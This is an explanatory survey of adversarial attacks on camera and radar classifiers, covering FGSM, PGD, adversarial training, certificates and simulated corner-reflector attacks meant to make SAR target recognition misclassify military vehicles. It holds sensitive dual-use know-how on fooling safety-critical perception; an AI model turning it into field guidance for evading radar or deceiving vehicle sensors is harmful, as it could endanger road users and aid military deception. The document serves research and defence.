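# Adversarial robustness of safety-critical radar and vision systems: threat models, certification and deployment risk

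## How classifiers are attacked and what a threat model states

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. It matters most where an output leads to a physical action, such as a car braking, a screener opening a suitcase, or an analyst marking a vehicle as a military target. Many systems used for these tasks now rely on neural networks to classify camera and radar data. These networks have a well-documented weakness: a change that a person would overlook or dismiss can make them give a wrong answer with high confidence. An input deliberately altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example.

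In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004, before modern neural networks. In 2013, research groups around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found that an attacker with full access to a model could compute such examples efficiently. NIST calls these evasion attacks because they alter only the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the adversary inserts or modifies training samples so that the model learns the wrong thing or reacts to a hidden trigger. Evasion is the natural concern for radar and camera systems already in service because it requires only some influence over the scene, the sensor or the data on its way to the model, whereas poisoning requires influence over the training process.

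### From the sensor to the action

When an automated car approaches another vehicle, light from that vehicle reaches a camera, and a processor turns the sensor's readings into an image. A neural network draws a box around the vehicle and assigns it a class. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path, which the car may combine with radar data (sensor fusion). Planning software then chooses a manoeuvre. A military surveillance radar follows a similar sequence, but its classifier is automatic target recognition (ATR) software, and an operator usually reviews the output before any action.

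A camera's lens focuses ambient light from each direction onto one spot of a sensor, where a grid of light-sensitive cells converts it into electric charge. Filters over the cells separate red, green and blue. The electronics turn the charges into numbers, often with 256 levels per colour, and software then corrects the colours and compresses the result. The classifier receives only this array of numbers. An attacker who alters the scene therefore needs a pattern that still works after the camera's processing and when distance, angle and lighting change.

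A radar transmits radio pulses and measures distance by timing the echoes. An echo that returns after one microsecond comes from an object 150 metres away. To distinguish two objects at the same distance, a radar needs a narrow beam, which requires a long antenna. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) simulates one. An aircraft or satellite records echoes at many points along its path, and a computer combines them as if a single antenna as long as that stretch of path had received them all. Each pixel of the resulting image shows how strongly one patch of ground reflects the pulses. Smooth surfaces that slope away from the radar look dark, metal corners look bright, and purpose-built corner reflectors look brighter still. The same tank can look quite different from another angle. Ordinary paint that deceives a camera may have no effect on a radar image. Changing a radar image requires objects that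 reflect or absorb radio waves, or a transmitter that imitates echoes.

An attacker can enter this chain at several points, and an error at one stage can affect those after it. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack through the scene itself, in which a fixed camouflage pattern on the attacker's vehicle shifts the box that a following car's detector draws around it. The shifted box passes to the tracker and the planner, so the vehicle appears to cut in and the following car brakes. The attacker needs no knowledge of the tracker or the planner. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack through the camera's front glass. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes one on the link between camera and detector, where an intruder on a nearby computer edits the video frames. This level of access is a strong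 assumption. Someone who already controls the video could also blank it or replay old footage, and the attack's own rules exclude crude whole-frame corruption.

The rest of the system can also stop a classifier's errors. A tracker may discard an object that appears in only one frame, a second sensor's readings may conflict with the first's, and an operator may look again. A high classifier error rate is therefore evidence about one component, and measuring its effect on the whole system requires a separate test.

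### Finding the worst small change

Researchers usually write the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Let x be the image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, y its correct class, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

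The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the L0 "norm" counts the pixels that differ. As written, the problem describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the adversary wants one specific wrong class and lowers the loss for that class instead.

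*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why tiny changes suffice by using a linear classifier, for which the problem can be solved by hand. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. To raise this score, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each of these changes raises the score, and together they raise it by ε × m × n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of pixels.

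A greyscale image of 128 by 128 has 16,384 pixels. Let ε be 1/255, a single brightness step in an 8-bit image, and let m be 0.05. The shift is then 16,384 × 0.05 ÷ 255, or about 3.2. If the score represents log-odds, that shift can turn 83% confidence in one class into 83% confidence in the other. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the changes to the score mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each pixel is brightened or darkened with equal probability, the typical shift is about 0.025, which is 128 times smaller. The attack is effective because its changes align with the weights, and its advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixels.

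A neural network is not linear, but close to a given input a linear function can approximate it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and his co-authors takes one full-size step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

A simple linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with a budget of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people, raised the error to 99%. A neural network trained on the full set of digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

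Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Their attack, FGSM, works, but later evidence weakens the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by computing where a network passes from one linear piece to the next. Clean images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and the network changed pieces more often in the attack direction than in a random one. The figure of 3.2 is therefore exact for a linear classifier but only a source of intuition for a deep one.

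Because the linear approximation gets worse with distance, a stronger attack takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the image to the edge of the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different images, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

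The same computation can serve as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, and the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or higher. Mądry's group used PGD instead and stated the aim as a problem with two layers:

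minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training finds the worst permitted change to each training image, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting loss. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, changes were limited to 8/255 per pixel value. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images.

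Training a network against too weak an attack can make it seem safer than it is. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an FGSM-trained network scored 84.89% on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four complementary attacks, at the same 8/255 budget.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states the attacker's perturbation budget, goal, knowledge, access to the system, resources and ability to repeat the attack. A robustness result reported with only the budget means little.

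An attacker of a target recognition system may aim to hide a real object, have the system misidentify it, or create a false target. A false target can be enough to stop a machine, though it may sound like the least harmful of the three. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the attacker's goal for the system as a whole, which it models as a set of states such as parking, lane keeping and stopped. If the attacker wants the vehicle in the stopped state, the best policy is to make the camera's model report a minor obstacle, because the vehicle is designed to stop in response.

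An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model completely, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between. These labels should be used with a statement of what the knowledge is about. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) distinguishes knowledge of the model from knowledge of the system around it, and an attacker can have much more of one than the other. The camouflage attacker described above may know the detector in full but nothing about the planner. The attacker who wants to stop the vehicle knows the whole state machine, with only limited knowledge of the models inside it.

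An attacker without access to the target model can still attack it, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. The attacker builds a substitute, attacks it with full knowledge of how it works, and tries the resulting examples on the target. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the attack's success depended heavily on the substitute. Under seven-step PGD, their robust network kept 50.0% accuracy when the attack used its own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained robust copy and 86.0% when it came from a copy with ordinary training, only slightly below the accuracy on clean images. In practice, a substitute is often easy to get. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) assumes an attacker who creates examples using public image encoders and transfers them to closed commercial models that read images and text.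 A radar model that works on secret data and has no similar public models is harder to attack this way.

An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Evaluations that left this attacker out have often overstated robustness. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than first reported once others attacked them properly. They also point out that if a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker, the evaluation is flawed, because the more powerful attacker could always copy the weaker one.

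The same paper ranks the changes an attacker may make on a scale that suits physical systems better than a norm does. A camouflaged military truck, for example, must still work as a truck but need not look unaltered. The strictest level requires that nobody can tell the altered input from the original. The next allows changes of any size that preserve the content, so a picture of a particular person must still show that person. Looser levels allow any input that arouses no suspicion, or any input that carries required content, as a spam message must carry its advertisement. The loosest level has no restrictions.

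The threat model for the lens attack is a reasonably complete example. The attacker has unattended access to the camera for about as long as routine parking or servicing allows, and may leave one or a few small scratches on the front glass. The attacker knows the approximate focal length, aperture, sensor size and focus setting and the family of model in use, and can query a substitute model beforehand. The attacker wants to cause a wrong depth estimate. After making the scratches, the attacker has no further access and does nothing more. Stating these assumptions lets readers dispute any of them.

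The cost of an attack and the number of attempts it takes receive less attention than they deserve. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That number is trivial against an online service and perhaps feasible against a car that the attacker has bought, but very large against a radar that the attacker never gets to operate. Repeated attempts also matter because an attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in twenty independent tries. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* therefore treats its own success rates as lower bounds, since an attacker can test variants in private and release only the one that works. Physical attacks are harder to repeat because each failure uses up material and may give the attacker away.

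### Small budgets and the missing attacker

Most of this literature nevertheless uses one simple rule, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by no more than ε in some norm. If a change is too small for a person to notice, the correct label cannot have changed, so a computer can score millions of attacks without anyone relabelling the images. Gradients make the attacks quick to compute, and defences can be compared by a single number. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that the rule applies to many kinds of model and fits common ideas about what people and machines can perceive. Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant it as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones.

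In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued that research had come to focus on a toy problem in which the attacker may only make changes that people can't notice. They found this rule in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which cited security as a motivation. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to follow the rule and found none. Their best-known example is an attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread a stop sign. The attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, yet papers often imagined a change so subtle that only the car would be fooled. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and deceives the classifier from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

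The norm is also a poor measure of visibility. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but counts as a large change in any of the usual norms. To demonstrate attacks that a small budget excludes, the group tested the strongest MNIST defence of the time, built by Mądry's team, which nobody had broken within its budget. They reduced its accuracy to zero by altering only background pixels, leaving the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries.

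The behaviour of real attackers supports the objection. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Web fraud is quite different from attacks on radar, but the study provides field evidence, which most of the literature lacks.

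There are three replies to this objection. In a partial dissent within the paper, Goodfellow argued that the errors an attacker finds by following gradients are predictable, repeatable and often common to many models, while a classifier's ordinary mistakes are scattered. He and his co-authors all accept that subtlety also has practical value. Someone will soon put a fallen sign back up, whereas an inconspicuous pattern may stay in place for months and let its maker deny any intent. White-box tests with small budgets also remain a sensible way to find out how a model behaves in the worst case. The objection succeeds against the narrower claim that a model with a good score under a small budget is therefore secure. For a camera on a public road or a radar over a battlefield, that claim holds only if the attacker would accept the budget, and few papers name such an attacker.

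### Robust accuracy, certificates and approval

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under particular attacks. It is an upper estimate, because a better attack may find errors that the tested ones missed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the same model had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Less thorough testing also inflates scores by smaller amounts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks to save computing time, and its figures were about half a point above the public ranking.

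The *RobustBench* ranking, maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a fair picture of progress. Its best CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack at the 8/255 budget. An ordinary model scores 94.78% and 0%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best robust accuracy of 62.12% at half that budget. Across 96 robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel found clean accuracy 7.6 points lower on average than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points.

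The protection can also be narrow. In an example from Croce and colleagues, the ordinary model correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but the fog result would matter to an operator of roadside cameras. All these figures come from stored benchmark images, not from a working sensor.

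A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the model's output stays the same for every change within a stated set, regardless of which attack produces the change. Randomised smoothing, for example, uses the model's outputs on many noisy copies of the input to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate for the stated budget.

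The certificate guarantees only that the prediction does not change within the certified region. Cullen and colleagues stress that it does not show that the prediction is correct or that the input is free of tampering. An image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues also give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. Labels expose such errors on a test set but are not available in service, and an operator who reads "certified" as "safe" has misunderstood the result.

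A robustness certificate is easily mistaken for regulatory approval, because "certification" in aviation and other regulated industries means an authority's acceptance of a product for use. The authority assesses the whole product in its intended conditions, including hardware faults, maintenance, human error and bad weather, most of which involve no adversary. A robustness certificate can be one item in the evidence for approval but cannot replace it, because a proof about every change of up to 8/255 per pixel does not establish what the system will do with glare on a wet runway or a bag over a stop sign.

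## Radar target recognition: the MSTAR attacks

Most published attacks on radar target recognition use one set of images from the 1990s, called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored it. A synthetic aperture radar from Sandia National Laboratory collected the images in the X-band, at about 9.6 GHz, with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Each standard image has 128 by 128 pixels and shows one vehicle near the centre. The ten classes include the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The radar recorded each vehicle from every direction, in steps of about one degree, and from more than one height.

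### Why near-perfect accuracy means little

Neural networks do very well on MSTAR. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, trained five of them and measured accuracies between 98.8% and 99.7%. Operators should not expect similar accuracy in the field, where recognizing targets is far harder than on MSTAR.

In the standard test, a network learns from 2,747 images taken with the radar looking down at 17° and must then classify 2,425 images taken at 15°. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists a single vehicle serial number for each class. Lemeire and colleagues point out that all the images of a class also show the same physical scene. A network can therefore classify every T-72 image correctly by learning to recognise one particular T-72 on one particular patch of ground, without ever having to recognise a second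 T-72 with different equipment or one half hidden under trees. MSTAR also offers harder tests, with larger changes of height or several versions of a vehicle, but Peng and colleagues chose the standard one for their attack.

A network can identify a vehicle's class from the ground around it. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, and found more influence in the background than on the vehicle. Such a network can appear robust to attacks on the vehicle because they leave the background unchanged.

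In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three network designs on MSTAR and again on FUSAR-Ship, a set of radar images of ships. Accuracy was between 92.3% and 97.6% on MSTAR's ten vehicle classes but between 45.0% and 54.5% on five classes of ship. The ship set had only 500 training images and very uneven classes, which may explain much of the gap, but high accuracy on MSTAR still did not predict high accuracy on FUSAR-Ship.

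Researchers still use MSTAR because radar images are expensive to collect and armed forces keep many of them secret. Lemeire and colleagues also needed many views of the same scene, which the other public datasets they considered lack. The fooling rates they and others report were measured on networks trained only on these ten vehicles. A fielded network with more varied training might be harder or easier to fool, and experiments on MSTAR cannot show which.

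### Scattering centres, corner reflectors and aspect angle

At 9.6 GHz, a radio wave is about three centimetres long, much shorter than a tank, so the echo from a vehicle is close to a sum of echoes from separate spots, such as corners, edges and curved plates. These spots, called scattering centres, appear in the image as bright points or short bright lines. Much of what a network can learn about a vehicle comes from their pattern.

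The attacks use a standard formula for this sum, the attributed scattering centre model. For a radar frequency f and a viewing direction φ, the total echo is

E(f, φ) = Σᵢ Aᵢ · (j f / f₀)^αᵢ · exp( −j (4πf/c) (xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ) ) · Dᵢ(f, φ).

Here Aᵢ is the strength of scattering centre i, xᵢ and yᵢ are its coordinates, and c is the speed of light. The exponential gives the phase of the echo, which depends on the distance the wave travels to the scattering centre and back. The exponent αᵢ describes how the echo changes with frequency relative to the radar's central frequency f₀. Its value depends on the scattering centre's shape, and is 1 for a three-sided corner and 0 for a sphere. The factor Dᵢ accounts for the scattering centre's length and orientation and for how its echo fades as the viewing angle changes. Seven numbers fully describe each scattering centre, and a Fourier transform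 turns the sum into an image. Because the transform is linear, an attacker can compute the image of an extra object separately and add it to the image of the vehicle.

A corner reflector is the most practical extra object. It has three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A wave that enters bounces from plate to plate and leaves in the direction it came from, so a small, cheap reflector with no power supply produces a bright spot. The return is strong over about 90° of compass direction, so four reflectors facing outwards can cover the full circle, though each is bright only from its own side.

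The aspect angle is the direction from which the radar views the target. It has two parts, the compass direction (azimuth) and the angle of incidence, measured from the vertical. A change of a few degrees can turn one surface away from the radar and bring another into view. The attacker usually has no control over the aspect angle and may not know it, which matters more than almost anything else about these attacks.

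### From pixel noise to scatterers on the vehicle

The first attacks on radar classifiers, around 2020, borrowed methods such as FGSM from work on photographs and changed the stored image pixel by pixel. In tests by Peng and colleagues, which changed each pixel by at most about 0.8/255, PGD fooled the general-purpose network MobileNetV2 on every image but fooled AConvNet, a small network designed for radar, on only 2.3% of images. Such attacks require the attacker to break into the radar's computer.

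Peng and colleagues replaced the noise with extra scattering centres, or scatterers, in an attack named SMGAA. The perturbation budget became a number of objects, from one to three. With I(Θ) as the simulated image of scatterers with parameters Θ, the attacker solves

maximise L(x + I(Θ), y) over Θ, with at most three scatterers.

The search starts from 100 random layouts and uses the network's gradients to improve them for up to 90 rounds. It limits each scatterer to the brightness of the brightest part of the vehicle. The test used 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had classified correctly before the attack. On average, one scatterer fooled the networks on 53.7% of images, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. With three, the rate ranged from 74.8% for MobileNetV2 to 93.0% for AlexNet.

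Ordinary image processing also weakened the scatterers much less than the noise. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut the average fooling rate of PGD from 42.4% to 3.1%, but that of one scatterer only from 53.7% to 40.1%. The researchers had matched the size of PGD's perturbation to the average change that a scatterer causes. This made the perturbation very small, and a larger one might have withstood the filter better. Still, radar systems routinely filter and rescale images, so an attack that a common filter removes is a weak threat.

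SMGAA is far from deployable in the field for two reasons. First, it can place scatterers in the vehicle's radar shadow, the area behind the vehicle that the pulses do not reach, where a real object would reflect almost nothing. Second, it starts from a finished image. A real attacker would have to position the objects before the radar passed, and so would have to predict the image, including the exact aspect angle.

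Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, dealt with the shadow. Their attack, OTSA, allows scatterers only on the vehicle. It adds a second term to the quantity that the attacker maximises:

L(F(x + I(Θ)), y) + (λ/N) Σᵢ S(xᵢ, yᵢ).

F is the classifier, N is the number of scatterers, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The score S is constant inside the vehicle's outline and drops steeply outside it, so it pulls stray scatterers back onto the vehicle without favouring any spot there. Objects on the vehicle can also travel with it, whereas the shadow moves whenever the radar views the scene from a new side.

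OTSA fooled AConvNet on 68%, 86% and 89% of images with one, two and three scatterers. SMGAA reached 47%, 62% and 67% when the researchers discarded any of its scatterers that fell outside the vehicle. This comparison puts SMGAA at a disadvantage, because it was not designed for that rule, but it also shows how much of SMGAA's earlier success depended on impossible positions. The sample was only 100 images. Ye and colleagues simulated every scatterer and considered only fixed viewing directions and stationary vehicles.

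Other attacks have physical-sounding names but have been tested only in simulation. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) has "Real Physics domain" in its title but reports simulation experiments on vehicle types from MSTAR, against a network its researchers had trained on simulated images. SAR-PATT, a 2025 attack by Luo and colleagues, adds triangular pieces of reflective material to the vehicle and computes their echoes with a public radar simulator. Lemeire and colleagues object that this simulator needs material-property data that is rarely available. They also point out that researchers across the field use "physical attack" for methods that nobody has physically carried out.

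### Reflectors for a radar at an unknown angle

SAIPAS, by Lemeire and colleagues at Adelaide University (2025, revised 2026), is the most careful of these simulations. It drops the assumption that the attacker knows where the radar will be, and therefore the aspect angle. The attacker aims to cause any misclassification, has full knowledge of the classifier and the radar's technical specification, and has the time and resources to place corner reflectors on and around the vehicle.

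The simulated radar resembles the one that collected the MSTAR data. It transmits at 9.6 GHz with a bandwidth of 591 MHz from a distance of 4.5 or 5 kilometres, and its platform moves at 50 metres per second. Each reflector has 30-centimetre sides. For every pulse, the simulation adds up the echoes along fifteen paths through the reflector, three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. It then puts the combined signal through the same measurement and focusing steps as a real radar. Each test image is the sum of the resulting simulated reflector image and a measured MSTAR image of the vehicle.

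The attacker must find one layout that works from every side. With O for the imaging process, S for the original scene and S̃(Θ) for the reflectors, the aim is to

maximise over Θ the average of L( f( O(S, θₙ, φₙ) + O(S̃(Θ), θₙ, φₙ) ), y ) over many viewing angles (θₙ, φₙ).

Here f is the classifier, θₙ the angle of incidence and φₙ the azimuth. With four reflectors, there were thirteen numbers to choose, because the researchers made the reflectors face evenly spaced directions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates, chose these numbers separately for each vehicle class. It used images about 10° apart in azimuth, and the researchers tested the result on the remaining images.

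The main target was AConvNet, which classified 99.6% of its test images correctly without an attack. The table shows how often each simulated attack fooled it on those correctly classified images, averaged over the ten classes.

| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the angle | Choice of layout | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | Optimised | 69.1% |
| Four | None | Random | 7.4% |
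| Three | None | Optimised | 40.7% |
| Eight | None | Optimised | 82.2% |
| One | Within 45° | Optimised | 47.3% |
| One | Exact | Optimised, tested on the same image | 99.2% |

Random placement is the most informative control. The random reflectors also faced four evenly spaced directions, so the radar could see one from any side, yet they fooled the network only 7.4% of the time. Bright spots alone do little, and the attacker's advantage comes from knowing how the network responds to them. However, if the random reflectors could fall anywhere in the scene and tilt at any angle, some were probably far from the vehicle or dim. Random positions close to the vehicle, with sensible tilts, would have been a stricter test of how much that knowledge helps.

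Using this knowledge also takes a lot of computation. For each class, the genetic algorithm at its given settings tries about 2,400 layouts and tests each on roughly 70 images or more, which requires well over 100,000 runs of the network. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so an attacker with an unlimited private copy would not need to know the network's internal details. An attacker who can only watch an enemy radar fly past cannot run this search.

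The number of reflectors mainly affects coverage. Three reflectors leave a quarter of the circle uncovered. If the attack had kept its four-reflector success rate in the other three quarters, its overall rate would have been about 52%, so the uncovered quarter accounts for much of the drop to 40.7%. With eight reflectors, at least two are in view from any direction, but eight take more work to install and are easier to notice.

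Knowing the viewing angle makes a large difference to an attacker. The 99.2% fooling rate was the best result for a single reflector at a known angle, but the researchers tested it only on the image for which they had optimised it, so it measures how well the search can fit one known image. When the same kind of attacker knew the angle only to within 45°, and the test covered all the images in that range, the rate fell to 47.3%. Earlier attacks, including SMGAA, assumed a known angle. SMGAA's 87.2% with three scatterers therefore does not make it a stronger attack than SAIPAS with 69.1%, because SAIPAS solves a much harder problem. Lemeire and colleagues decline to rank the attacks by fooling rate because each simulation limits and models its objects differently, and an unrealistic one can easily score high.

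The type of radar determines which of these conditions applies. Lemeire's team counted 48 radar satellites operated by ICEYE and seven by Capella Space in mid-2025. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so an attacker could often narrow down the viewing angle in advance. An attacker can't do this for a military aircraft, which can also return for a second look from another direction that may well give the right class.

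The attacker also needs measured images of the vehicle to be hidden, taken in the same place, because SAIPAS optimises its layout on them. Spacing those images 90° apart instead of 10°, which left about four views at each height, reduced the fooling rate from 69.1% to 37.0%. An army cannot easily obtain the images that a foreign radar would record of its tank, even though it can photograph the tank from every side.

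### What the simulation leaves out

The model of the reflector itself is sound, since it builds on a 1995 method whose predictions agree closely with measurements. The way the reflectors are combined with the vehicle is weaker. SAIPAS adds the reflector and vehicle images together, which ignores waves that bounce between the hull and a reflector. It also ignores occlusion, so a reflector behind the turret still appears in the image. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how many viewing angles the attack covers. They also had to choose the strength of the reflectors' echoes, because MSTAR records brightness on an arbitrary scale. They made a reflector facing the radar half as bright as the brightest pixel of a typical vehicle. The choice is reasonable, but a real reflector could be brighter or fainter relative to the vehicle, and the optimised layout would then no longer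 be the best.

A crew in the field would face further difficulties. The simulation assumes that every reflector has exactly its computed position and direction, and it leaves out mud, rough ground and any deviation of the aircraft from its planned path. The search can also choose positions that block a hatch, a gun sight or a moving part. OTSA kept every reflector on the hull, so the vehicle could move with them in place. SAIPAS may also put reflectors on the ground around the vehicle, and the crew must set these out again if the vehicle moves.

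Lemeire and colleagues found no validated end-to-end test in the literature, in which a radar flies over real objects and a classifier then fails on the resulting image. A team with an aircraft, a vehicle and four metal reflectors could run one and answer most of the questions about multiple bounces and placement errors. Until someone publishes such a test, the 69.1% rate is a prediction of what would happen in the field, based on real images of vehicles and simulated images of reflectors. The research organisation RAND has studied whether an armed force would find the attack worth the trouble.

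### Attackers without the model or its data

An attacker who cannot obtain the classifier has to build a substitute and rely on the attack transferring to the original. For SMGAA with three scatterers, the average fooling rate fell from 87.2% on the network under direct attack to 25.7% on other networks. SAIPAS layouts optimised on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Layouts optimised on the other four networks lost more of their effect when transferred, and MobileNetV2 was the most resistant whichever substitute the attacker used.

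All these networks were trained on MSTAR, so the experiments assume an attacker who lacks the model but has the defender's training data. That is an odd assumption when the data are a military secret. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied a more plausible attacker. An army knows the shape of its own vehicles in detail, so it can simulate radar images of them, train a substitute network on the simulations and compute the attack on that network. The study used SAMPLE, a public dataset that pairs simulated radar images with measured ones, and tested the attacks on eleven networks trained on the measured images.

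With a budget of 16/255 per pixel, the attacker's best average success rate was about 80% when the substitute model was trained on measured images and about 40% when it was trained on simulated ones. Simulated and measured images of the same vehicle differ in brightness and detail, and a substitute trained on simulations responds to different features. The 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues also gives a method for narrowing the gap. The attacker adds random noise to a copy of the simulated images, uses it in place of the real data it lacks, and adjusts the substitute until its attacks transfer better.

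The 40% success rate against a secret classifier comes from pixel noise with a large perturbation budget, so it again assumes that the attacker can edit the image. The researchers suggest that scatterer attacks could use the same approach. Armed forces have most reason to fear an attacker who has no access to the model, the measured data or the flight plan, and who must still put every reflector in the right place. None of the fooling rates for SMGAA, OTSA or SAIPAS measures how often such an attacker would succeed.

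### Training radar classifiers against attack

Adversarial training works on radar images as it does on photographs, and has the same weakness, which is that the protection is limited to the kind of attack used in training. Peng and colleagues showed this with three copies of AConvNet: one trained normally, one trained against a quick version of SMGAA with three scatterers, and one trained against PGD. The table gives the accuracy of each.

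| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained against scatterers | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD at 4/255 | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training against PGD protected the network very well against PGD but hardly at all against scatterers. Training against scatterers made it much more robust to scatterers but more vulnerable to pixel noise than an undefended network. Neither method reduced accuracy on clean images much. A developer therefore has to decide which attacker to prepare for. For a radar whose computer is well guarded, objects on the ground are the more plausible threat, but three scatterers still defeated the network trained against them on more than half of the images.

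ARMOR, a method published by Wickramasinghe and colleagues in March 2026, is designed to resist pixel noise and produces radar classifiers small enough for the limited computers on board satellites. It trains a network against PGD at 8/255, then removes the parts that contribute least, checking after each removal that robustness has not fallen too far. It then stores the remaining weights at lower precision. Before compression, the three networks classified 92.3% to 97.6% of clean MSTAR images correctly, and 75.4% to 83.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at the same budget. Compression had little effect on robustness, with AlexNet's accuracy under attack falling from 75.4% to 73.1% as the network became 18 times smaller.

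These results are good, but PGD was the only attack tested. ARMOR's evaluation includes no scatterers, although Tian Ye is a lead author of both ARMOR and OTSA. In the 2022 experiment, a PGD-trained AConvNet scored 86.5% against PGD and 10.9% against three scatterers. ARMOR trained different networks with a larger budget and might do better, but that would need to be tested. PGD alone is also a lenient test, as the gap between PGD and AutoAttack results on photographs has shown.

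*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) did test a defence against both kinds of attack. The defence generates views of the vehicle from other angles and takes a vote over the network's classifications of them. It kept 85.6% accuracy against three OTSA scatterers, compared with 30.5% for the undefended network. However, the attacks were not adapted to the defence, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knew about the vote would look for scatterers that the view generator carries over into its new images. SAIPAS already searches for layouts that mislead a classifier from many sides at once, and neither ARMOR nor the voting defence has been tested against it.

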